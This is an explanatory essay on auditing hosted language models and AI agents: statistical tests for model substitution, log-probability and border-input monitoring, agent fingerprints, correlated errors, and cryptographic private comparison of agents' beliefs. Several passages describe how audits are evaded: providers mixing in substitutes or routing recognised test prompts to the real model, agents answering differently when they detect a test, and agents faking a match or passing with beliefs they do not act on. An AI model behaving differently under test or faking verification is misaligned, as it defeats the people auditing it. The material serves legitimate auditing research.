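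Statisticians have worked out how many answers a tester needs to detect a distance of *e* when there are *n* possible answers. Ignoring constant factors, a tester who knows one of the distributions exactly needs about √*n*/*e*² answers. A tester who knows neither needs the larger of *n*^(2/3)/*e*^(4/3) and √*n*/*e*² from each model. With 10,000 possible answers and a distance of 0.5, these formulas give 400 answers in the first case and about 1,170 from each model in the second.

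The tester needs so few answers because it can count repeats. Suppose the advertised model chooses evenly among 10,000 answers and the substitute chooses evenly among only 5,000 of them, so *e* is 0.5. Any 400 answers form 79,800 pairs. The tester should see about eight matching pairs from the advertised model and 16 from the substitute, even though it has seen at most 4% of the possible answers. Smaller distances take many more answers to detect. At a distance of 0.1, both formulas give 10,000 answers.

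Free text makes *n* far too large for this. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, which has 128,256 tokens to choose from at each step. A 250-token answer then has about 10^1,277 possible versions, and the square root of that is about 10^638. Almost all of these versions are gibberish that no model would write, but a few hundred real answers may still contain no repeats. Practical tests instead measure how much the answers resemble each other, reduce each answer to one number, or ask for only a single token.

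### Measuring how much answers resemble each other

Gao and colleagues used a kernel two-sample test. A kernel is a rule that scores how similar two answers are, and theirs counts the positions where both answers have the same token. The test computes the average similarity between two answers from the first model, between two answers from the second, and between one answer from each. It adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third. The result, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is zero on average if the models are the same.

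In the depot example, two answers from the first model match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The match rate is 50% for two answers from the second model, and also 50% for one answer from each model. The discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If both models said "open" 70% of the time, all three averages would be 0.58 and the discrepancy would be zero.

In a small sample, the discrepancy between identical models can be above or below zero by chance, so the tester needs to know how large a value to expect. The tester can estimate this by repeatedly mixing the two sets of answers, splitting them at random and recomputing the discrepancy. If the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester reports a difference. When the models are identical, this rule gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

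Gao and colleagues tried the test on five models, using versions that they had quantised or watermarked (altered so that the text carries a detectable statistical pattern). They had each version continue 25 short Wikipedia passages and collected an average of ten answers per passage, each up to 50 tokens long. The test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%, but it was much weaker at detecting models stored in 16 bits instead of 32. When the researchers replaced one model with another, the test detected every swap except those between some Llama models, which it detected only about three quarters of the time.

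The test can miss differences between agents because it compares answers one position at a time. Suppose one agent always says that exactly one of the tunnel and the bridge is open, choosing between them at random. Another says half the time that both are open and half the time that both are closed. Each agent calls the tunnel open half the time and the bridge open half the time, so the discrepancy is zero. But the two agents never give the same answer, so their total variation distance is 1.

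In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one provider. Nine companies were selling access to four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints, or 35%, served a different distribution from the published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. One provider's version of a small Llama model was about as far from Meta's as a different company's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was. The test can't show whether a provider quantised the model, changed a setting or made a mistake. (Liang co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this.)

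### When the provider tries to pass the test

Cai and colleagues examined how well these tests detect a dishonest provider. Asking a model to identify itself was nearly useless. The answers often gave the right family and developer, but gave the right size or level of quantisation less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could usually make a model give a false identity. Programs trained to recognise a model's style had earlier identified different models about 98% of the time, but they did no better than guessing when Cai and colleagues used them to distinguish quantised models from the originals.

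The kernel test also did much worse than in the original study, with power below 20% on smaller models quantised to 8 bits. Part of the reason may be that the original study's median of 77.4% also covers coarser changes, such as 4-bit versions and watermarks. The test worked better on larger models, but a provider could defeat it by mixing models. When only 20% of the answers came from the quantised version, the power fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate.

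Mixing makes substitution harder to detect because it shrinks the distance between the distributions. If a fraction *q* of the answers comes from the substitute, the total variation distance falls from *e* to *qe*. By the first formula above, detecting a mix with 20% substitutes takes 25 times as many answers as detecting a full replacement. But the provider loses most of its savings, since it still has to run the expensive model for the other 80%.

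A provider can also recognise the test. If an auditor always sends the same benchmark questions, the provider can route those to the real model and everything else to the cheap one. More generally, an agent that recognises a test may answer differently than it would in ordinary use.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that is harder to recognise. It uses ordinary questions from real conversations and asks the provider each one only once. The tester needs its own copy of the advertised model, which answers each question 100 times. The test then has three steps:

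1. Score every answer by how surprising it is to the tester's copy. At each position, the copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
2. Find where the provider's answer falls among the 100 scores from the copy. For example, an answer more surprising than 83 of them has a position of 0.83.
3. Repeat this for 100 questions and check whether the positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

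If the provider is serving the right model, its answer is another draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to fall at any position. If the positions bunch together, for example near 1, the provider is serving something else.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted answers from zero to 100% and measured the test's power at each share. The table shows the average power over this range for their test and for the kernel test with the same number of requests. A test that detected every mix with more than 40% substitutes and no others would score 0.6. A test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

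| What the provider mixes in | Rank test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B in 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3B in 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B in 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 9B in 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3B in 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B in 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma or Mistral with a hidden prompt that removes its restrictions | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

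Both tests are good at detecting a hidden prompt, but neither can reliably detect an 8-bit version of the model from 100 requests. For the rank test, the tester pays the provider for only 100 short answers but also has to generate 10,000 answers on its own hardware, so the test works only for models with published weights. Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider that knows how the test works and reroutes the questions most likely to expose a substitution.

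### Tests that need only one token

A model computes a probability for every token before it picks one, and some interfaces return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. A tester can learn far more from these log probabilities than from the chosen token. If a model's probability of saying "open" falls from 70% to 69%, a tester needs thousands of answers to notice the change from the answers alone, but may need only a few if it can see the probabilities.

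In practice the numbers fluctuate slightly, because the provider handles each request alongside others and on different machines. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, therefore average over ten requests. In each request they send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the log probabilities. They then compare the average for each token with its average from an earlier period, using the same shuffling method as the kernel test.

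To measure how small a change the method can detect, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five models. Some alterations were tiny, such as a single step of further training on one conversation. The table shows how well three methods separated the altered models from the originals. Accuracy is the chance that a method scores a comparison of the original with an altered model higher than a comparison of the original with itself, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

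| Method | Accuracy | Cost of a year's hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice questions on algebra | 0.878 | $332 |
| Kernel test | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two methods overlap, so there is only weak evidence that log probabilities are more accurate than the algebra questions. Their costs differ by a factor of more than two thousand. At the prices that Chauvin and colleagues used, $0.14 a year pays for about one request an hour, so a full set of ten takes about ten hours to collect.

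They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Nobody outside the providers knows how many of these were real. Two providers replied to questions about earlier suspected changes, but neither would give details.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned log probabilities. Their 2026 paper describes a method that works without them. It uses prompts called border inputs, for which two tokens are tied as the most likely next token.

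Border inputs are useful when the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, is low. If the first of two tokens scores *g* higher than the second, a model at temperature *T* picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)), ignoring all other tokens. If the scores are tied, each token comes up half the time at any temperature. Suppose a small change to the model then raises the first token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.25%, and the tester would need well over 100,000 answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a handful of answers is enough.

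On an ordinary prompt, if the top token is already ahead by a full point, a model at a low temperature picks it every time, both before and after a small change to the model. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes impossible to detect on a prompt with a single leading token, but ever easier to detect on almost any prompt where tokens tie for the lead.

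Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and fluctuations in the computation make them common enough to find. The tester sends random short prompts three times each at zero temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer as border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They collect 50 reference answers for each of five border inputs, and each later check needs only three answers per input.

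When two answers are exactly tied, three samples will all match a quarter of the time, which makes the tie look broken. This happens on all five prompts at once only about 0.1% of the time, so averaging over several prompts prevents most false alarms. On a wider set of altered models than before, the method reached an accuracy of 0.9 with hourly full checks that cost $2.20 a year. The kernel test, even at zero temperature, cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

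Over 23 days, the method found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints. One matched a public announcement by Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. This confirms that the method can detect a real replacement, but the causes of the other seven changes are less certain.

Both methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so they cannot detect a substitute that the provider has served from the start. Providers can also easily recognise or block the test prompts. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 tokens from some of its models when the requests came through the reseller OpenRouter. For some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, providers hide those steps, so the tester never sees the first token. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026)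 proposes testing such models through the reasoning summaries that providers release.

### Fingerprints of whole agents

An agent combines a language model with a prompt, tools and a program that decides what to do next. Developers use regression tests to check whether a change to any of these parts has made the agent worse. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a program for running regression tests on agents that behave partly at random.

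It runs the agent many times on the same task and gives one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose the agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and does so in 45 of 50 runs. The observed success rate is 90%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. If it succeeds in 180 of 200 runs, the lower end of that range rises to just above 85% and the agent passes.

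AgentAssay can also check the evidence after every run and stop as soon as it is strong enough. This is Wald's sequential test, a standard statistical method. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a success rate is still 90% or has fallen to 80%, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100. By the formulas in the paper, the sequential test needs about 54 on average, whichever rate is true. (The paper's own example gives 52 if the agent is unchanged and 34 if it has become worse, but the second number doesn't follow from its formula.)

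A pass or fail verdict uses only one bit of information from each run. AgentAssay's behavioural fingerprint keeps more. It turns the record of a run, including which tools the agent used and how it worked towards an answer, into a short list of numbers. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints from before and after the change. (Here the tester computes the fingerprint, but agents can also compute fingerprints of their own beliefs.)

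Bhardwaj supports the limits on false alarms and misses with mathematical proofs, most of which apply well-known statistics. The proofs assume that the runs are independent and that the agent stays the same during the test. Bhardwaj also ran experiments with five language models and three types of task, using 7,605 runs that cost $227 in total. In these experiments, fingerprints detected 86% of the changes, while pass or fail results detected none. Sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78%.

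The fingerprint's advantage also depends on assuming that a few numbers capture the behaviour that matters. If a routing agent uses the same tools in the same order but starts sending vans to the wrong depot, its fingerprint may hardly change. The 0% for pass or fail results may mean that the changes affected how the agents worked but hardly affected how often they succeeded. In that case, the fingerprints detected a difference but not necessarily a deterioration. All the figures come from the program's own developer.

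The vaccine supplier couldn't use such fingerprints unless the haulage firm shared its records, because A2A doesn't show which tools the other agent uses. The three verdicts and the sequential test need only the agent's answers.

### From the same model to the same beliefs

The supplier learns little about what the routing agent believes from knowing which model is answering. The agent's belief about depot 212 may come from its system prompt or from a file it consults, so two agents with the same model can disagree about the depot. The tests above would detect some of these differences, since a changed prompt usually affects even the first token, but they would miss a change in a file that the agent opens only when someone asks for a route.

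A model can also fail an identity test without any change in belief. When Zhu and colleagues tested one provider's version of a Mistral model, the kernel test reported a difference every time. The provider was leaving out a space at the start of each answer. Once they put the space back, the test reported a difference only 21% of the time. Quantisation also often has little effect on beliefs. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, a large Llama model correctly answered 78.2% of the questions in a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit version answered 77.8%.

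Identity tests are more useful for deciding when to repeat a test of beliefs. Suppose the supplier has spent a week checking the routing agent's answers about roads and depots. If the supplier can also send prompts directly to the model behind the agent, it can check the model every hour for a few dollars a year and repeat the week-long test only when the model changes. It would still have to ask separately about anything the agent looks up.

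Different models can also hold the same beliefs. One test is to ask both the same questions and count how often they agree, but two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%. If they choose evenly among the three wrong options, they give the same wrong answer on a third of that 1%. They therefore agree on about 81.3% of the questions, even though their errors are independent.

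To correct for this, the tester subtracts the expected agreement from the observed agreement and divides by the largest difference possible, which is 1 minus the expected agreement. If the two models agree on 88% of the questions, the corrected figure is (0.88 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. Two models that are right only 60% of the time would agree on 41.3% of the questions by chance, so the same 88% gives them a corrected figure of about 0.80, which means they agree much more often than their accuracy alone would explain.

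Researchers have found that language models share many of their mistakes. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similar correction that also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. They found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

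Shared mistakes are better evidence of shared beliefs than shared correct answers, but they don't prove that one model learned from the other or that both learned from the same source. Some questions are hard for everyone, and some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

Finding shared mistakes also takes many questions when the models are accurate. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only one question in a hundred. A tester would have to ask each model 5,000 questions to find about 50 that both get wrong. The tester would expect the models to give the same wrong answer on about 17 of those 50 if they choose evenly among the wrong options, and on 30 if they match 60% of the time.

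## Comparing beliefs that both agents keep secret

If the routing agent sent the planning agent its whole world model, the planning agent could compare the two models entry by entry and find every difference at once, without thousands of probes. But the haulage firm has good reasons to refuse, and the supplier has much the same reasons for keeping its own model private.

### Why an agent withholds its beliefs

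A bargaining agent can lose money by revealing what it thinks a deal is worth. Suppose a delivery costs the haulage firm 400 euros. The supplier values it at either 600 or 700 euros, and the firm considers both equally likely. If the firm asks for 600, the supplier always accepts and the firm earns 200. If it asks for 700, the supplier accepts only half the time, so the firm earns 150 on average. The firm therefore asks for 600, and a supplier that values the delivery at 700 gains 100 euros. If that supplier reveals its valuation, the firm will ask for 700 and the supplier will gain nothing. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses situations like this, in which one side sets the terms and uses whatever it learns to leave the other no better off than without a deal.

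The haulage firm has other reasons for secrecy. It may have paid to collect its figures on traffic delays, and a competitor could copy them. Its agent's memory also contains the addresses and orders of other customers. Disclosure can also expose a weakness. For example, if the records show that only one driver knows the mountain pass, a rival learns whom to hire away.

Sending the model might not help anyway, because two separately trained networks can store the same belief in different forms, and the planning agent might be unable to read what it received. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) raise a similar problem in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. An agent's commitments may be implicit in its network's weights, and other agents may not understand them unless the developers have coordinated.

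Sometimes an agent gains by revealing one thing and nothing else. In a small game from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), player A goes left or right, and player B then chooses among the outcomes on that side. A judges each side by its worst outcome for A, so A goes right and B gets 2 points. If B truthfully commits to a particular choice on the left, A no longer has to allow for the other outcome there, so A goes left and B gets 3.

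### When silence counts as bad news

According to a well-known argument, withholding information is pointless when an agent can prove what it knows and can't fake the proof. DiGiovanni and Clifton trace this argument to 1981 papers by the economists Grossman and Milgrom.

Suppose a haulage firm's on-time rate is 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100%, all equally likely, and the supplier pays one euro per trip for each percentage point it expects. If every firm stays silent, the supplier expects 80% and pays 80 euros. Firms at 90% and 100% can earn more by opening their records, so they do. The supplier then knows that a silent firm is at 80% or below, and pays it the average of 70 euros. Now the firm at 80% opens its records, which lowers the payment to silent firms to 65 euros, so the firm at 70% does the same. Only the firm at 60% stays silent, so the supplier can infer its rate. Economists call this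 unravelling.

If unravelling always happened, a tester could ask for evidence and assume the worst about any agent that refused. DiGiovanni and Clifton list several conditions under which it fails:

- **Disclosure is costly.** Suppose opening the records requires an audit that costs 12 euros per trip. Firms at 90% and 100% still pay for it. The firm at 80% would be left with 68 euros, which is less than the 70 it gets by staying silent with the firms at 60% and 70%.
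- **The agent may have nothing to show.** Suppose half of all firms keep no records, whatever their on-time rate. A silent firm may then be a good one without proof, so the supplier pays silent firms about 76 euros. Firms at 60% and 70% that do have records can hide among them.
- **The proof reveals something else.** An agent may be willing to prove one fact but unable to do so without exposing another that would hurt it.

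The bargaining example shows that a party's ability to prove its valuation can leave it worse off. If the supplier stays silent whatever its valuation, the firm asks for 600 euros. But a supplier with a valuation of 600 loses nothing by proving it. If such suppliers always do so, the firm concludes that a silent supplier values the delivery at 700 and asks for 700 euros. Both patterns are stable, because no supplier can gain by changing its own behaviour. The second leaves the supplier worse off than if nobody could prove anything, a possibility that *From Design to Disclosure* also points out.

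An agent can also disclose part of what it knows, for example by proving only that its on-time rate is at least 80%. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) compares agents that can commit in advance to a rule for what they will reveal with agents that cannot. It points out that agents without this ability can never do better, and identifies conditions under which they do equally well.

### Disclosing only to agents that commit

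In DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example, two countries are close to war over some territory. Country 1 offers to split it, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 could let inspectors in to prove that it is strong, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack.

The numbers in this example are invented. The territory is worth 100 points, and each side loses 10 points if they go to war, whoever wins. A strong country 2 wins the war 70% of the time and a weak one 20%, so fighting is worth 60 points to a strong country 2 and 10 to a weak one. Country 1 thinks there is only a 20% chance that country 2 is strong. If it offers 10 points, a weak country accepts and a strong one fights, which gives country 1 an average of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76 points. Offering 60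 would always avoid war but leave country 1 with only 40, so it offers 10.

If country 1 attacks the weak point, it gains 10 points and country 2 loses 30. The weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places, and country 1 loses 20 points if it attacks the wrong one, so it attacks only if it knows the location. The table shows the results when country 2 is in fact strong.

| What country 2 does | What follows | Country 1 | Country 2 |
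|---|---|---|---|
| Admits no inspectors | Country 1 offers 10, and they fight | 20 | 60 |
| Admits inspectors unconditionally | Country 1 offers 60, then attacks the weak point | 50 | 30 |
| Admits inspectors only if country 1 has committed to a fair split and no attack | They split the territory 30 to 70 | 30 | 70 |

Unconditional disclosure would prevent the war but leave country 2 with half of what it gets by fighting, so country 2 keeps the inspectors out. Conditional disclosure leaves both countries better off than war.

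In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each agent submits a commitment device, a binding rule that can depend on the other agents' devices. The rule determines what the agent does and which agents it tells its private information. If every agent submits its agreed device, they disclose their private information to each other and carry out the agreed plan. If one agent submits a different device, the others tell it nothing and punish it.

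DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome in which each agent expects at least what it could secure if all the others punished it and withheld their information. An earlier result by Forges allowed binding commitments but not verified disclosure, so it covered only outcomes that also gave no agent a reason to lie about itself. Verification removes this restriction. However, the theorem doesn't determine which outcome the agents will choose. A split of 35 to 65 would also leave both countries better off than war, and they could still fail to agree on which split to accept.

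### Comparing a million entries with 122 bits

Two agents can check whether they agree without disclosing everything they believe. If both cooperate, they can compare very long lists of beliefs with a very short message.

Suppose each agent holds a list of a million whole numbers in an agreed order, such as the drive time in seconds for each of a million routes. Let *p* be the prime number 2^61 − 1, which is about 2.3 billion billion. The planning agent treats its entries *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ as the coefficients of a polynomial:

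*A*(*x*) = *a*₁ + *a*₂*x* + *a*₃*x*² + … + *a*ₙ*x*^(*n*−1).

All calculations keep only the remainder after division by *p*, so every result fits into 61 bits. The comparison has three steps:

1. The planning agent picks a random number *r* between 0 and *p* − 1 and computes *A*(*r*), which takes about a million multiplications.
2. It sends *r* and *A*(*r*) to the routing agent. At 61 bits each, that makes 122 bits.
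3. The routing agent builds a polynomial *B* from its own list, computes *B*(*r*) and checks whether it equals *A*(*r*).

The value *A*(*r*) is a fingerprint of the list, a short value computed from it that is rarely the same for different lists. Identical lists always have the same fingerprint, so the test gives no false alarms. If the lists differ, *A* − *B* is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 999,999. Such a polynomial equals zero for at most 999,999 values of *x*, and because *p* is prime, this also holds for remainders. The test misses the difference only if *r* is one of those values, which has a probability of at most 999,999/*p*, or about 4 × 10^−13.

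Looking up entries at random works far less well. If the lists have 1,000,000 entries each and differ in only one, 1,000 random lookups have a 0.1% chance of finding it. Sending the positions alone takes about 20,000 bits.

*A*(*r*) depends on every entry in the list, whereas a random lookup depends on only one. As a smaller example, suppose the lists are (3, 5, 1) and (3, 5, 4) and the prime is 11. The table shows the values of both polynomials for every possible *r*.

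| *r* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5*r* + *r*² | 3 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 + 5*r* + 4*r*² | 3 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 2 |

The lists differ in one of three entries, but the rows differ in ten of eleven places. Each row is the Reed–Solomon encoding of a list, which turns any difference between two short lists into many differences between two long rows. With a prime near 2^61, the rows would be far too long to write down, but the agents compute only one entry of each.

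If the fingerprints differ, the agents can find an entry on which they disagree by repeatedly halving the lists. They compare fingerprints of the first halves to learn which half contains a difference, then split that half in the same way. Narrowing a million entries down to one takes twenty rounds and another 2,440 bits.

With hourly random probes, two agents needed more than eight days on average to notice a single difference among 1,000 facts. If they compared one fingerprint an hour instead, they would notice it at the next check.

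However, the routing agent has to cooperate. A tester can't compute *B*(*r*) from ordinary answers without asking about every entry, and a dishonest agent could report a match without computing anything. The planning agent can make lying harder by sending only *r* and asking for *B*(*r*). The routing agent can then fake a match only if it knows or can guess the planning agent's list.

### When a fingerprint gives the belief away

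A short fingerprint can still reveal the belief it was computed from. Suppose each agent has a forecast for rain, given as a whole percentage from 1 to 100. The polynomial fingerprint of a list with one entry is the entry itself, so sending it reveals the forecast. The agents could instead use a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. But the routing agent can apply the function to all 100 possible forecasts and see which result matches the one it received.

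Pinkas, in *Cryptographic techniques for privacy-preserving data mining*, describes a guessing attack using the example of two teachers who each suspect a student of cheating. They want to know whether they suspect the same student, without revealing any names if they don't. If they compare one-way values of the names, each can find the other's suspect by computing the value for every student in the class. A long list is just as exposed if the other agent already knows all but one of its entries.

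Ordinary conversation also reveals information about what each agent is keeping secret. The teachers might ask each other questions such as "Is yours in the front half of the room?" Each answer rules out half of the students, so the teachers will often have narrowed the list considerably before they find out that they disagree.

Computer scientists have studied such problems since the 1980s. In *Protocols for Secure Computations*, Yao asked how two millionaires could find out who is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. If they only want to know whether they are equally rich, the problem is called the socialist millionaires' problem, and a method that solves it is a private equality test. In *Improved User Authentication in Off-The-Record Messaging*, Alexander and Goldberg applied one to instant messaging, where two people can check that they are talking to each other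 by testing whether both know the same secret.

In *Comparing Information Without Leaking It*, Fagin, Naor and Winkler (1996) looked for methods for comparing secrets that ordinary people could use. In their story, two managers have each received a confidential complaint and want to know whether it came from the same person. A good method should let them learn only whether the names match, keep outsiders from learning anything, and prevent either manager from gaining by cheating. It should also be simple and work at a distance. Fagin and colleagues judged that cryptographic solutions did well on everything except simplicity.

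The online version of *Comparing Information Without Leaking It* includes one of the simplest methods, which Miki Ajtai suggested. The managers set out twenty identical cups, one for each possible name, with the name in front of it. Each manager puts a folded slip saying "Yes" in the cup of the person who complained to him and a folded slip saying "No" in each of the others. They then remove the names, shuffle the cups and look for one that contains two "Yes" slips. The managers have to be in the same room, so software agents can't use this method.

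### A private test with sealed envelopes

Another method by Fagin and colleagues uses sealed envelopes and also works digitally. The Weizmann Institute's *The Envelope Please* explains it for the two managers. Suppose the planning and routing agents forecast rain on a scale from 0 to 7, written as three binary digits. The planning agent forecasts 5 (101) and the routing agent forecasts 4 (100).

1. For each of the three digits, each agent picks two random numbers from 0 to 999. It seals one in an envelope marked 0 and the other in an envelope marked 1, and keeps a copy of all six numbers.
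2. The agents exchange envelopes.
3. Each agent opens one envelope from each pair, the one that matches its own digit, without letting the other agent see which. It adds up the three numbers.
4. Each agent picks out the same three digits from its own numbers and adds those to the sum. It keeps only the last three digits of the total.
5. The agents compare totals.

| Digit | Planning agent's numbers for 0 and 1 | Routing agent's numbers for 0 and 1 | Planning agent's digit | Routing agent's digit |
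|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 412 and 87 | 158 and 729 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 650 and 233 | 346 and 815 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 604 and 371 | 518 and 92 | 1 | 0 |

The planning agent adds 729 + 346 + 92 from the envelopes it opened and 87 + 650 + 371 from its own numbers, which makes 2,275, so its total is 275. The routing agent adds 87 + 650 + 604 and 729 + 346 + 518, which makes 2,934, so its total is 934. The totals differ, so the forecasts differ too. If the routing agent's forecast had also been 101, it would have added the same six numbers as the planning agent and reached 275.

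The planning agent can't work out the routing agent's forecast from the total of 934. For any forecast except 101, the routing agent's total includes at least one number from an envelope that the planning agent never opened. That number could be anything from 0 to 999, so all seven other forecasts are equally consistent with 934. For the same reason, the routing agent can't work out the planning agent's forecast. Different forecasts give the same total by chance once in 1,000 tests, but the agents can make this as rare as they like by using longer random numbers.

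The protection depends on each agent opening only one envelope from each pair. If the planning agent secretly opened them all, it could compute the total for each of the eight forecasts and see which one gives 934. Software agents can enforce the rule with oblivious transfer, in which one agent offers two numbers and the other receives one without revealing which. In the version that Pinkas describes, the receiver makes two encryption keys but can decrypt messages for only one. The sender encrypts the first number with the first key and the second with the second key, so the receiver can read only one number.

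A receiver that breaks the rules could make two keys and be able to decrypt messages encrypted with either. Pinkas distinguishes such a malicious party from a semi-honest one, which follows the method but tries to learn what it can from the messages. To stop a malicious receiver, the sender can demand a zero-knowledge proof that the receiver made the keys correctly, without learning which one the receiver can use.

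The last step also lets an agent cheat. The agent that announces its total second could repeat the first agent's number to fake a match, or learn the result and then say nothing. If both agents seal their totals before either opens one, neither can copy the other, but an agent can still refuse to open its own total after seeing the other's. Traore, Boudot and Schoenmakers, in *A fair and efficient solution to the socialist millionaires’ problem*, presented a fair test that convinces both players that the result is correct.

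The test takes little computation. A forecast from 1 to 100 needs seven binary digits, so the agents carry out seven oblivious transfers in each direction. Pinkas estimated that computers of the time could do about a hundred a second. The agents can also combine the envelopes with the fingerprint to compare a million entries privately, even if the entries are easy to guess. They agree on a random *r*, compute their 61-bit fingerprints and run the envelope test on those. That takes 122 transfers, or just over a second at that rate.

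### What can go wrong with a private match

All these methods compare encodings, so the agents first have to agree on what the entries mean and how to write them. If one agent records drive times in minutes and the other in seconds, their fingerprints will differ even if they agree about every road. Both agents can also record depot 212 as "open" when one means open today and the other means open to refrigerated vans. The test will then show a match even though their beliefs differ, and a van carrying vaccine may arrive when nobody is there to unload it.

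An exact test also treats near-agreement as disagreement, so forecasts of 29% and 31% fail just as 1% and 99% do. Rounding to the nearest ten helps with some pairs, but 34% and 36% still round to different numbers. The agents can instead run two tests, one that groups forecasts into 20–29, 30–39 and so on, and another that groups them into 25–34, 35–44 and so on. Two forecasts no more than five points apart always match in at least one of the tests, and forecasts ten or more points apart never match in either.

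A more general solution is to compute privately whether the two beliefs differ by less than some limit. Yao developed a method for computing any function this way. One agent writes the function as a circuit of simple logic gates and encrypts the table of each gate, and the other can decrypt only the entries it needs for the final answer. Pinkas estimates that each gate takes 40 to 64 bytes, so a circuit of 100 gates would need about 4 to 6 kilobytes. Additions and comparisons need only small circuits, but Pinkas doesn't expect the method to work for a function whose inputs are two entire databases with millions of entries.

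Even a perfect private test reveals its result, and repeated tests can reveal the belief. If the forecasts match, each agent knows the other's exactly. If they don't, each can rule out one of 100 possibilities, which is only about 0.015 bits of information. But an agent that enters a different forecast each time will find the other's after about 50 tests on average. The supplier can prevent this by limiting the number of tests. With three tests per forecast, the haulage firm has at most a 3% chance of finding the right one if all 100 are equally likely.

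Pinkas points out that the standard definition of privacy doesn't cover an agent that changes its input in this way, because the agent learns nothing that it couldn't learn by lying to a trusted go-between. The definition assumes that something outside the test ensures honest inputs, and the agents' own interests may do so. If the supplier and the haulage firm both lose money when a van drives to a closed depot, both want the comparison to be right, though they may not both want this when they are negotiating over price.

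An agent can also enter a belief that it doesn't act on. The routing agent could pass the test with the sales department's list and still plan its routes from a different file. An encrypted comparison is no better than a plain question at detecting this. The tester would have to look at the agent's choices or at the program that produces them.

### Could AI agents show each other their code?

Software agents, unlike people, might be able to let others read the program that makes their decisions. Game theorists have studied what would happen if they could. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) cites a program by McAfee that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In a game where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, two copies of this program cooperate, and neither player can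 gain by switching to a different program.

A single added comment in the other player's code makes the program defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) recounts that later researchers designed programs that cooperate when they can prove the other program will too, even if its code is different.

DiGiovanni and Clifton use a different method, which also covers private information. Their program simulates the other agents' programs, and discloses its private information and cooperates if they do. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε at every level of the simulation. This ends the loop but makes the program slightly exploitable. An agent that deviates can gain at most (1 − ε)^−2 − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2% for ε = 0.01. A smaller ε reduces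 this gain but makes the simulations run deeper, and the number of calls grows exponentially with depth.

Agents that can read each other's code won't necessarily cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) models agents that can see only part of each other's programs. It proves that if a pair of actions is stable in the original game, then programs that always take those actions are also stable, however much the agents can see. Two programs that always defect therefore remain stable even if each agent can read the other's whole program.

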